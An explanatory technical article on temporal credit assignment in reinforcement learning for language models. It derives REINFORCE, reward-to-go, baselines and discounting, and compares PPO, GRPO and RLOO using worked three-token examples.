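# Temporal credit assignment and the limits of reward-to-go in language-model reinforcement learning

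## What happens when a language model is trained on one final score?

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each decision in a long sequence contributed to a result that arrives only at the end. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Developers of language models now face it routinely, because they let a model write a complete answer, score it with one number, and use that number to adjust the probability of every piece of text in the answer. One score can lead to hundreds, or hundreds of thousands, of separate adjustments.

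### From tokens to a score

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this process as autoregressive, meaning that each prediction depends on the text before it. That text, which consists of the user's prompt and all the tokens generated so far, is called the prefix. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the prefix, and this mapping from prefixes to probabilities is called a policy. A sampler draws one token from those probabilities and appends it to the prefix, and the process repeats until the sampler draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. One complete answer is called a rollout.

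The draw is the only random part. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, stress how unusual this is for reinforcement learning. A robot that takes the same step twice may end up in two different places, whereas adding a given token to a given prefix always yields the same new prefix. The probability of a whole answer is therefore just the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken at its own prefix. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

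$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here π is the policy, x the prompt, and y an answer of T tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.2, and its log-probability is −0.693 − 0.693 − 0.223 = −1.609. Because the answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, any training rule that pushes on the total, such as one based on a single final score, also pushes on every token's term.

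Earlier phases of training don't need such a trick. In pretraining, and in fine-tuning on example answers, the text already exists and the model has to predict each next token, so the error signal at position 400 measures how well it predicted token 400. In reinforcement learning, the model has no reference text. It writes its own answer and receives a terminal reward, a single score for the whole answer.

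That score has two main sources. One is a reward model, which developers build from human preferences. Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and mark one as better, which yields a preference pair. The developers then take a language model, fit it with an output that returns a single number, and train it so that the gap between two answers' numbers predicts which answer people preferred. In the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

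$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. As Lambert notes, only differences count: adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A reward of 3 from such a model therefore means nothing until one knows what other answers get. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, whose recipe ChatGPT largely followed, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning itself.

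The other source is a verifier, a program that checks correctness. It compares the final number in a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs generated code against unit tests, and typically returns 1 or 0. In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI used verifiers in a small final stage of training for its Tülu 3 models, on roughly 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek then made verifiers central to training its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and continued the training until performance on a set of benchmarks levelled off. Yang and colleagues add a third option, in which a language model grades the answer directly. They also describe reward models that score each reasoning step, but say that the typical arrangement is zero reward at every intermediate token and one score at the end.

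Many recipes that use human preferences also penalize the policy slightly for drifting away from the model it started as. Some compute this penalty token by token, so the policy does receive a little reward before the final score. The penalty doesn't measure whether the answer is good, however, and according to Lambert, many recipes for reasoning models now leave it out.

### The credit assignment problem

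Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. In 1961 Minsky observed that a win in a game like chess follows "a vast number of internal decisions", and asked how a learning machine could divide the credit among them. He thought that dividing it equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth, could work if the decisions were sufficiently independent, but that the more independent they were, the worse the machine was at solving problems. He preferred to break a task into subgoals and reward success on each.

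Later researchers have rephrased Minsky's question many times. The versions that Pignatelli and colleagues collect include how relevant past decisions were to a given outcome and how much an action influences future rewards. They find that the field agrees informally on what credit is, but that its mathematical nature "remains poorly understood and defined". The two versions show why, since the first concerns a result that has already happened and the second concerns results that might happen, so a number that measures one may not measure the other.

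The problem grows with the length of the answer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives typical figures:

| Kind of task | Typical length of one rollout |
|---|---|
| Chat reply, or an easy mathematics problem | about 500 tokens |
| Hard competition mathematics | 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens |
| Agent at work with tools, over 10 to more than 100 turns | 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens |

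DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. A right-or-wrong verdict provides at most one bit of information to guide all those token choices. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, agents took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. Zhang regards equal credit for every token as crude but workable on shorter answers. It becomes steadily less informative on long agent runs, because one wrong tool call on turn 3 can make an attempt fail, and dozens of sound later actions then receive the same penalty.

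### One choice or a chain of choices

Researchers describe the training task in two ways. The first is as a bandit problem, in which the model receives a prompt, chooses one complete answer from a very large set, and gets a score that ends the episode. The second is as a Markov decision process, the usual framework of reinforcement learning, in which every prefix is a state, every token is an action, and the reward is zero until the last action. In both cases, practitioners usually don't discount rewards, which would make them count for less the later they come, so the final score counts as much for the first token as for the last.

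*Back to Basics* (2024) argues for treating the whole answer as a single choice, as in a bandit problem. Only the end token receives a score, and the text changes in a fully predictable way as the model writes, so the paper argues that a training method does not need to model half-finished answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also attributes the main appeal of this approach to predictable dynamics, which leave no environment to explore and so allow simpler training methods. However, a bandit has no room for rewards that guide the learner partway through an answer. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues against the bandit approach because a bandit policy maps a prompt to a distribution over whole sentences, which leaves out the fact that the model composes each sentence token by token. The paper therefore places rewards on tokens.

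When a model writes an answer in one go, we can describe the whole answer as one choice or each token as a separate choice. Both descriptions assign the same probability and score to any given answer, so they disagree less about facts than they seem to. But asking whether the third token was a good choice makes sense only if each token is a choice. The question then has a definite answer, even if nobody computes it. Whether that answer is worth computing is an empirical question.

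When a language model acts as an agent, it receives text between turns that it did not write and cannot fully predict, such as a web page or a program's error message. Zhang therefore describes agent training as a process over turns, in which the model sees only part of the environment's state and randomness comes from the environment's replies as well as from the sampler. The argument in *Back to Basics* relies on predictable dynamics, a premise that does not hold for agents. Credit assignment for agents also has to identify both which turn mattered and which tokens within that turn mattered.

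### Three training methods

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains a second network, called a critic, alongside the policy. The critic predicts from any prefix how the finished answer will score, and PPO uses those predictions to give different tokens different credit. PPO also clips its objective so that moving a token's probability too far in one update brings no extra gain.

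Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method used to train DeepSeek-R1, has no critic. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Every token in an answer then gets the same weight (broadcast credit).

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

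Yang and colleagues find that methods without a critic currently dominate among those that learn from sampled answers. They also find that nearly all methods rely on the score an answer actually received rather than a learned prediction.

### A three-token example

Suppose a model answers a problem in exactly three tokens. The first is "Sure" or "Well", each with probability 0.5, and has no effect on what follows. The second is a good method (G) or a bad one (B), also with probability 0.5 each. The third is the last step, which is correct with probability 0.8 after G and 0.2 after B. A verifier gives a correct answer 1 and any other answer 0.

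The value of a prefix is the expected final score if the current policy continues from that prefix. The value is 0.8 after G and 0.2 after B, since those are the chances of a correct last step. Before the method token, the model is equally likely to choose G or B, so the value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The value is also 0.5 at the start, because the opener does not affect the expected score. Once the answer is complete, the score is known and replaces the value.

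The one-step advantage of a token is the value just after it minus the value just before it. Textbooks usually define an advantage as the expected return from taking an action in a state minus the expected return from that state. The two definitions are equivalent for text because adding a token to a prefix leads to exactly one new prefix.

| Token | Value before | Value after | One-step advantage |
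|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" or "Well" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| G | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Correct last step after G | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Wrong last step after G | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Correct last step after B | 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Wrong last step after B | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The same final token can have a different advantage depending on what came before it. A correct last step has an advantage of 0.2 after G, because success was already likely, and 0.8 after B. The advantages along any one answer add up to the final score minus the value at the start. For "Sure", G and a correct step, the sum is 0 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which equals 1 − 0.5.

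These numbers depend on the policy as well as the text. Suppose that further training teaches the model to recover from the bad method, so that the last step comes out correct after B with probability 0.6. The value after B is then 0.6, the value before the method token rises to 0.7, and the advantage of G shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, even though the good method is exactly as good as before.

We can work out every value in this example by hand. A real model has too many possible continuations for that, and the training code has only the text and score of each rollout. In the example, one rollout in ten uses the bad method but gets the last step right and scores 1, while another one in ten uses the good method but slips at the end and scores 0. So for a fifth of all rollouts, the final score is misleading about the one token that mostly determined the answer.

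## Why does an early token receive the whole final score?

The basic training rule multiplies the push on every token by the final score. In the three-token example, the rule therefore reinforces the bad method whenever a lucky last step makes up for it. On average, though, the rule still pushes in the right direction. A short calculation shows why, starting from the model's expected score, which developers want to raise.

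### From the expected score to a push on each token

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and R(y) for the final score of an answer y. The expected score on a prompt x is the score of every possible answer, weighted by its probability:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

Training needs the gradient of J, written ∇J, which lists how fast the expected score changes as each parameter changes. The score of a given text does not depend on θ, so only the probabilities move:

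$$\nabla J = \sum_{y} R(y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because it runs over every possible answer. Sampling doesn't help yet either. An average over rollouts weights each answer by its probability, and the sum in this form has no such weight. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, solve the problem with the standard log-derivative trick. The gradient of a logarithm equals the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this puts the missing probability back:

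$$\nabla J = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The symbol E means an average over rollouts, so a developer can now estimate the gradient by sampling some answers and scoring them. Finally, the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If s_t is the prefix before token t, then

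$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Each term in the sum is one token's contribution to the update. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely after its prefix, and the score sets how far to move. Each token's gradient is multiplied by the full score R(y) because the calculation never divides the score among the tokens.

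The full score appears in all T terms, rather than being divided among them, because the probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. In the earlier answer, those probabilities were 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. If training raises any one of them by 10%, the probability of the whole answer also rises by 10%, from 0.2 to 0.22.

In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) derived the rule for small neural networks that choose their outputs at random, and named the family of methods REINFORCE. In one version, a network runs for k steps and receives a single score at the end. Williams imagined a separate copy of the network for each step, which turns the sequence of decisions into one large network in which every part receives the same score. He proved that the average update points along the gradient of the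 expected score, provided that all parameters share one learning rate.

The theorem covers the average direction of each update, not where training ends up. Williams gives the example of a simple learner with two possible actions. On average, it always moves towards the better action, but it always has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one.

We can check the rule on the choice between G and B. Suppose the model picks G with probability p = σ(z) and B otherwise, and the parameter z starts at 0, so p starts at 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability of the model's choice with respect to z is 1 − p when it picks G and −p when it picks B. At the start, these are +0.5 and −0.5.

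| Method | Last step | Share of rollouts | Score | Push on z | Share × push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | Correct | 0.4 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.20 |
| G | Wrong | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Correct | 0.1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| B | Wrong | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four rollouts in ten push the model towards the good method, and one in ten pushes it towards the bad one. The average push is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. This matches the slope of the expected score, 0.2 + 0.6σ(z), which at z = 0 is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

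The same formula shows that equal weights don't produce equal changes. If the model already picked G with probability 0.99, a correct answer that used G would push z by only 0.01. Broadcast credit therefore moves choices the model was unsure about much more than those it was nearly certain to make.

The derivation also covers agents, whose rollouts include unpredictable text from outside the model, such as web pages and error messages. The probability of this text is part of the probability of the whole rollout, but it does not depend on θ. Its gradient is therefore zero, as Shen and colleagues show for environments in general, and only the tokens that the model chose contribute to the sum.

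### Why rewards earned earlier drop out

Now suppose that rewards arrive throughout an answer, with r_k arriving at token k, and that R(y) is their sum. The rule would then multiply the push on token 300 by a total that includes whatever the answer had already earned by token 100. Token 300 cannot have affected that. Textbooks therefore replace the total with the reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards that arrive at or after the token:

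$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$$

This replacement leaves the expected gradient unchanged. To see why, fix a prefix s. All the rewards earned before the next token are now settled, and their sum is some constant c. The average contribution of c to the push, over all possible next tokens a, is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, c\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = c \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = c\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

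The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so raising some lowers others by the same total amount. If "Sure" earned an immediate reward of 2, that reward would add 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the push on z after G and subtract 1 after B. G and B are equally likely, so these contributions cancel on average. A single rollout includes only one of them, so removing such contributions makes the estimate less noisy.

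The same argument doesn't eliminate later rewards, and *Extra Material*, written for OpenAI's Spinning Up course, explains why with an everyday example. Each morning, a person is equally likely to go for a jog or go to work early. Knowing what happened beforehand doesn't change those odds, but knowing that the person went to work early rules out the jog.

The three-token example works the same way. Half of all rollouts end in a correct answer, and 80% of those used G. Among correct answers, the average gradient for the method token is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. Multiplying by the 0.5 probability of a correct answer gives 0.15 again. The whole learning signal for the method token comes from G appearing more often in correct answers than in rollouts overall.

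Lecturers often justify reward-to-go with the words "by causality". *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* (Siboni, 2026) finds that this hides the step where the past rewards vanish, and reorders the derivation so that they never appear. A reward at token 5 depends only on the first five tokens. Its expected value therefore depends only on the probabilities of those tokens, and the gradient of that expected value has five terms, one for each token. If we write out the gradient for every reward this way and collect the terms for token 3, they include the rewards from token 3 onward, but not those at tokens 1 and 2.

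Siboni does not claim a new theorem, and both derivations give the same estimator. Williams had already sketched the idea in 1992, when he suggested treating a sequence with many rewards as a set of overlapping episodes that all start at the beginning.

### What happens with only one reward

A terminal reward makes this refinement useless. If r_1 to r_{T−1} are all zero and the last token receives R(y), then

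$$G_1 = G_2 = \dots = G_T = R(y)$$

Reward-to-go removes the rewards that come before a token. Here no reward comes before any token, so reward-to-go equals the whole final score for every token, including the first. In Siboni's version, the single reward depends on the complete answer, which contains every token. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) identifies this equality as the source of the core formula in GRPO and in two related methods without a critic, ReMax and RLOO.

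It is easy to go wrong here. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, corrects his own earlier statement that treating each token as a separate action gives a noisier estimate than treating the whole answer as one action. He writes out both estimators:

$$\hat g_{\text{single}} = R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t), \qquad \hat g_{\text{multi}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

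With a single pass-or-fail score at the end, the reward-to-go G_t equals the whole score R(y) at every token, so the multi-step estimator and the one that uses R(y) are identical on every rollout, not just on average. When rewards arrive on individual tokens, the multi-step estimator should be less noisy, contrary to what Jang said. He was thinking of noise that grows with the length of the answer, but that noise grows in both estimators.

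For the plain rule with a terminal reward, it doesn't matter whether we describe an answer as one choice or as a chain of choices. The distinction matters once a method adds something that varies from token to token, such as a critic's prediction or a reward for each step.

He and colleagues question placing the whole reward on the last token, because a person can grasp the core idea of a response after reading 80% of it. Each token may have a true reward of its own that nobody has measured. Their main theorem shows that if the final score equals the sum of these unknown token rewards, the final score alone is enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient, meaning one that is right on average.

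The earlier cancellation also works in the opposite direction. Suppose G earns 0.6 and a correct last step earns 0.4, but the trainer receives only the total of 1. The exact reward-to-go for the last step is 0.4, but the trainer uses 1. The extra 0.6 was already settled when the model drew the last token, so its average effect on the update is zero. Placing the reward at the end is therefore bookkeeping and doesn't imply that the last token earned all of it.

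However, the theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. An unbiased estimate is right on average over unlimited rollouts, but training has a limited number. Williams had already found REINFORCE slow, and the version with one score per episode "especially slow". This did not surprise him, because that version works by "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

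### How a shared prefix gives the score its meaning

When a rollout with the method token G scores 1, G receives credit for a last step that the model had not yet written when it chose G. This is reasonable because the model draws every later token with G in the prefix, so choosing G changes the odds of everything that follows. Estimating those odds requires averaging over many rollouts that start the same way.

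Suppose the model writes 1,000 answers and the results match the probabilities exactly:

| Answers that begin with | Number | Correct | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 500 | 250 | 0.5 |
| "Well" | 500 | 250 | 0.5 |
| "Sure", G | 250 | 200 | 0.8 |
| "Sure", B | 250 | 50 | 0.2 |
| "Well", G | 250 | 200 | 0.8 |
| "Well", B | 250 | 50 | 0.2 |

With either opener, the average score is 0.8 after G and 0.2 after B, which are the values of the prefixes ending in those tokens. Both openers average 0.5, so training favors neither on average, although each receives a full point of credit in half of its rollouts.

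A further proof in OpenAI's *Extra Material* makes this general by taking the average in two stages. First fix everything up to and including token t, and average over all the ways the answer might continue. The gradient for token t is the same in all of these continuations, so only the score varies, and it averages out to the expected score given the prefix and the token. Then average over prefixes and tokens. Because adding a token to a prefix always gives the same new prefix, we can write the result for text with a terminal reward in terms of V, the value of a prefix:

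$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} V(s_{t+1})\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Pignatelli and colleagues describe such values as turning a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present. The score is a single noisy sample of that value. After G, the value is 0.8, but the score is always 1 or 0.

The average credit for G is 0.8, but its one-step advantage is 0.3. The difference of 0.5 is the value of the prefix before the method token. This value is fixed before the model chooses between G and B, so it doesn't affect the expected gradient, for the same reason that earlier rewards don't.

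A token also has to receive credit for what comes later because training has no other way to account for its consequences. If the model picks G more often, more of its last steps will follow a good method. One might expect the gradient to need a separate term for this shift in which prefixes occur. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that it doesn't. Their policy gradient theorem, in the notation used here, is

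$$\nabla J = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s, a)$$

where d(s) measures how often the policy reaches prefix s, and Q(s, a) is the expected score after adding token a to it. The formula contains no gradient of d. The effect of an early choice on which prefixes come later is already part of Q for that choice. If we cut off credit for G at the moment the model wrote it, G would earn nothing, B would earn nothing, and the model would never learn to prefer the good method.

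The early token's credit depends on whatever the current policy does next, including its mistakes. Suppose the model has only just begun to use the good method, G, and completes it correctly one time in ten, while it still reaches a correct answer after B two times in ten. G averages 0.1 and B averages 0.2, so training makes G less likely. The gradient is correct here, because picking G more often would lower the expected score for now. But it doesn't account for how well the model might use G after more practice.

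Averages like those in the table are rarely available in a real training run because long prefixes hardly ever repeat. If each token in a prefix has probability 0.9, a second rollout has about a 12% chance of matching the first 20 tokens and less than a one-in-a-billion chance of matching the first 200. Each prefix therefore typically contributes one score, and the averaging happens across many updates to parameters that similar prefixes share. The theorem by He and colleagues includes an average over answers with the same prefix, but estimating it directly requires sampling extra continuations from points inside the answer.

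### When reward-to-go does vary by position

The penalty for drifting away from the starting model makes reward-to-go vary when a recipe charges it token by token. It is known as a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Shen and colleagues give the usual form for PPO. Each token receives −β times its log-ratio, the logarithm of its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting model. The last token also receives the score. Take β = 0.1, a score of 1, and log-ratios of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5:

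| Token | Log-ratio | Reward at this token | Reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.94 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.01 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | 0.95 |

The second token gets 0.96 because its reward-to-go excludes the 0.02 penalty on the first token. If we treated the answer as a single action, all three tokens would get 0.94.

These small differences can add up. Over 1,000 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.01, the same penalty totals 1, as much as the score. The reward-to-go of a correct answer would then rise from about 0 at the first token to about 1 at the last. It rises because less of the penalty remains at each later token, so the increase doesn't show which tokens made the answer correct.

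PPO implementations compute these penalties once, when the model writes the answer, and then hold them fixed. This leaves out the part of the gradient that comes from the penalty's dependence on θ. At the policy that wrote the answer, that part is −β times the average gradient of the log-probability, which is zero by the same cancellation as before. GRPO keeps the KL penalty out of the reward and subtracts it separately from the training objective, so its credit from the final score stays the same at every token.

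Agents can also earn rewards between turns. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trains language models on a task in which they repeatedly choose one of several options with unknown rewards. Each turn ends with a choice, and only the turn's last token receives the reward. With rewards of 1, 0 and 1 over three turns and no discounting, every token in the first turn would have a reward-to-go of 2, and every token in the other two would have 1.

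Reward-to-go can thus distinguish between turns, but not between tokens within a turn. *SeeUPO* (2026) discusses a corresponding approach that treats each complete turn as one action. But many agents receive only a single score after the last turn, so reward-to-go is the same throughout the rollout. Rewards for individual reasoning steps, when available, can also make it vary.

### What discounting would change

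A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every token of delay. With a terminal reward, the reward-to-go at token t becomes

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} R(y)$$

so tokens near the end get more credit than tokens near the beginning. Even a mild discount has a drastic effect on text:

| Discount per token | Share of the score at the first of 1,000 tokens | Share at the first of 23,000 tokens |
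|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | effectively 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.0000000001 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

DeepSeek-R1 needed about 23,000 tokens to answer an AIME problem. At a discount of 0.99, training would hardly affect the opening of such a long answer, even though the opening often determines how the model approaches the problem.

*Hista and Numca* (2026) and *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) both describe the usual choice of γ = 1, which avoids this. A discount keeps the sum of future rewards finite in tasks that never end, and Sutton and colleagues allow γ = 1 only in tasks that finish. As Shen and colleagues point out, every answer finishes, so text generation doesn't need a discount for that purpose.

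The formula for G_t is also not the whole story. He and colleagues show that the exact gradient of a discounted objective contains a further factor of γ^{t−1} on token t. With a terminal reward, the two factors multiply to give

$$\gamma^{t-1} \cdot \gamma^{T-t} R(y) = \gamma^{T-1} R(y)$$

which no longer depends on t. Every token in the answer again gets the same credit. The version that favours late tokens arises when a formula leaves out the extra factor, as the general reward-to-go formula in Shen and colleagues does. For text this does no harm, since they set γ to 1.

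Exact discounting would therefore change the relative value of answers, but not of tokens within an answer. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer of 500 tokens would be worth 0.61 and one of 1,000 tokens 0.37. Setting γ to 1 removes this pressure towards brevity, so a correct solution earns the same score whether it takes 500 tokens or 30,000. Developers who want shorter answers have to reward them separately.

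Because the earliest tokens receive the whole final score, chance events late in an answer also affect them at full strength. Discounting the score by its distance from each token would reduce this noise, but only by shrinking everything the early tokens receive. With one terminal reward, the discount multiplies a token's useful signal and its noise by the same number, so the model would learn how to begin an answer more slowly but no more accurately. Shen and colleagues report that several implementations with a critic compromise by leaving the final score undiscounted but applying a discount slightly below 1 when they combine the critic's predictions, to limit noise on long answers.

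## What does subtracting an average score remove, and what noise is left?

The final score that multiplies each token's gradient reflects how easy the prompt was, the token's own effect, and the effects of all the other tokens. Only the token's own effect should determine its weight. One-step advantages can separate these three parts exactly.

### The score as a sum of one-step advantages

Write A_t for the one-step advantage of token t. As in the three-token example, the advantages along any answer add up to the final score minus the value at the start, because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

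$$R(y) = V(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t$$

The value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the token probabilities, so each advantage averages zero given the prefix before it. For example, after G, the last step has an advantage of +0.2 with probability 0.8 and −0.8 with probability 0.2, which average to zero. The values form a martingale, which means the best forecast of the next value is the current one.

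It follows that the advantages of different tokens are uncorrelated. Once an earlier advantage is settled, a later one still averages zero, so their product averages zero too. They aren't independent, since a correct last step is worth 0.2 after G and 0.8 after B. But zero correlation is enough for the variances to add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{Var}(A_t)$$

| Token | Possible advantages | Variance |
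|---|---|---|
| Opener | 0 | 0 |
| Method | +0.3, −0.3 | 0.09 |
| Last step | +0.2, −0.8 after G; +0.8, −0.2 after B | 0.16 |
| Final score | | 0.25 |

The last step accounts for 64% of the variance in the score, all of which is noise when assigning credit to the method token.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves this decomposition for a score that measures how harmful an answer is, and uses it to explain why safety training mostly changes an answer's first tokens. Nothing in the proof depends on the score measuring harm. Young then substitutes the sum into the policy gradient and asks which parts survive in the average push on token t. The starting value and the advantages of earlier tokens drop out for the same reason that earlier rewards do. A later token's advantage averages zero whichever token the model drew at t. Only the token's own advantage remains:

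$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

For the choice between G and B, the gradient with respect to z is +0.5 after G and −0.5 after B. Weighting it by the advantage gives a push of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 after G and (−0.3) × (−0.5) = 0.15 after B. If training could use this weight, every rollout would give the right push. With the final score as the weight, the push from a single rollout is +0.5, 0 or −0.5, and is right only on average.

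Agents need one more term because the value of the prefix can jump without any choice by the model when a web page or a program's output arrives between turns. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) splits an episode's return into the average return, the effects of the agent's actions (skill) and the effects of the environment's responses (luck). Suppose that a web server rather than the model decided the last step in the example, with the same probabilities. Every token's weight would still include the variance of 0.16, but no token would have caused it, and training could not reduce it.

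### What a baseline removes

A baseline b is a number subtracted from the score. It must not depend on the answer that the trainer is judging. Under that condition, its average contribution to the update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

by the same cancellation that removes earlier rewards. For a single token, the baseline may also depend on the prefix, as a critic's prediction does. So any allowed baseline leaves the expected gradient alone, and a good one makes individual updates less noisy.

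The natural choice is the average score on the prompt, which is the value at the start and equals 0.5 in the example. The table compares three possible weights, assuming that the opener has its own parameter, which works like z.

| Weight | Average push on method | Variance | Average push on opener | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.15 | 0.1025 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Final score − 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.0625 |
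| Own one-step advantage | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting one number per prompt can't remove the last step's luck from the method token's credit, or the effects of both later tokens from the opener's credit.

For a token that has no effect, the noise is proportional to the average squared weight. Without a baseline, this is the variance of the score plus the square of its average. Subtracting the average leaves only the variance. This reduces the noise much less on hard tasks, where the average score is low, than on easy ones. On a pass-or-fail task that the model gets right 90% of the time, the average squared weight falls from 0.9 to 0.09. With a success rate of 10%, it falls only from 0.1 to 0.09.

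Subtracting the average score matters most when the scores come from a reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary. If we added 10 to every score in the example, the average push on the method token would still be 0.15, but the variance on the opener would rise from 0.125 to about 27.6. Subtracting the average reduces that variance to 0.0625, with or without the added 10.

A weighted average of the scores is a slightly better number to subtract than the plain average. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) uses an older result, that the variance is smallest when each answer's weight is proportional to the squared size of its gradient. If tokens have gradients of similar size that point in unrelated directions, the weight is proportional to the answer's length. With equally many correct answers of 100 tokens and wrong answers of 200, the best baseline would then be 100/300 = 0.33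 instead of 0.5.

This also qualifies the statement in Lambert's textbook that an accurately computed advantage gives the lowest possible variance. In the example, that holds when G and B are equally likely. If the model picks G with probability 0.8, the average score is 0.68, but subtracting 0.32 gives the lowest variance because the rarer choice, B, has a much larger gradient. Subtracting 0.32 instead of 0.68 reduces the variance on the method token from 0.046 to 0.026.

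### RLOO and GRPO

The true average score on a prompt is unknown, so methods without a critic estimate it from a group of G answers to the same prompt. (G here is the group size, not the good method.) REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each answer with the average of the others:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

The model samples the answers independently, so the other scores don't depend on answer i and the baseline proof applies. GRPO uses the average of the whole group, and also divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

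$$\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}$$

For four answers that score 1, 1, 0 and 0, RLOO gives weights of +2/3, +2/3, −2/3 and −2/3. GRPO gives +1, +1, −1 and −1, because the average and standard deviation of the scores are both 0.5. Both methods give every token in an answer the same weight. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this by writing the GRPO update as one advantage per answer multiplied by the summed gradients of that answer's tokens.

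GRPO's average includes the score it is subtracted from, which breaks the condition on baselines but does little harm. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting the average of a group of G answers gives 1 − 1/G times the true gradient in expectation. With four answers, the expected update is three quarters of the right size and points in the right direction. The paper adds that the gradient's overall size has little effect on popular optimizers.

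For a pass-or-fail score, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, but not the average direction of the update on any single prompt. Take two groups of eight answers, one with four correct and the other with seven. Before the division, the absolute values of the weights in the second group add up to 44% of the total in the first. Afterwards, they add up to 66%. GRPO thus gives extra influence to prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division for this reason.

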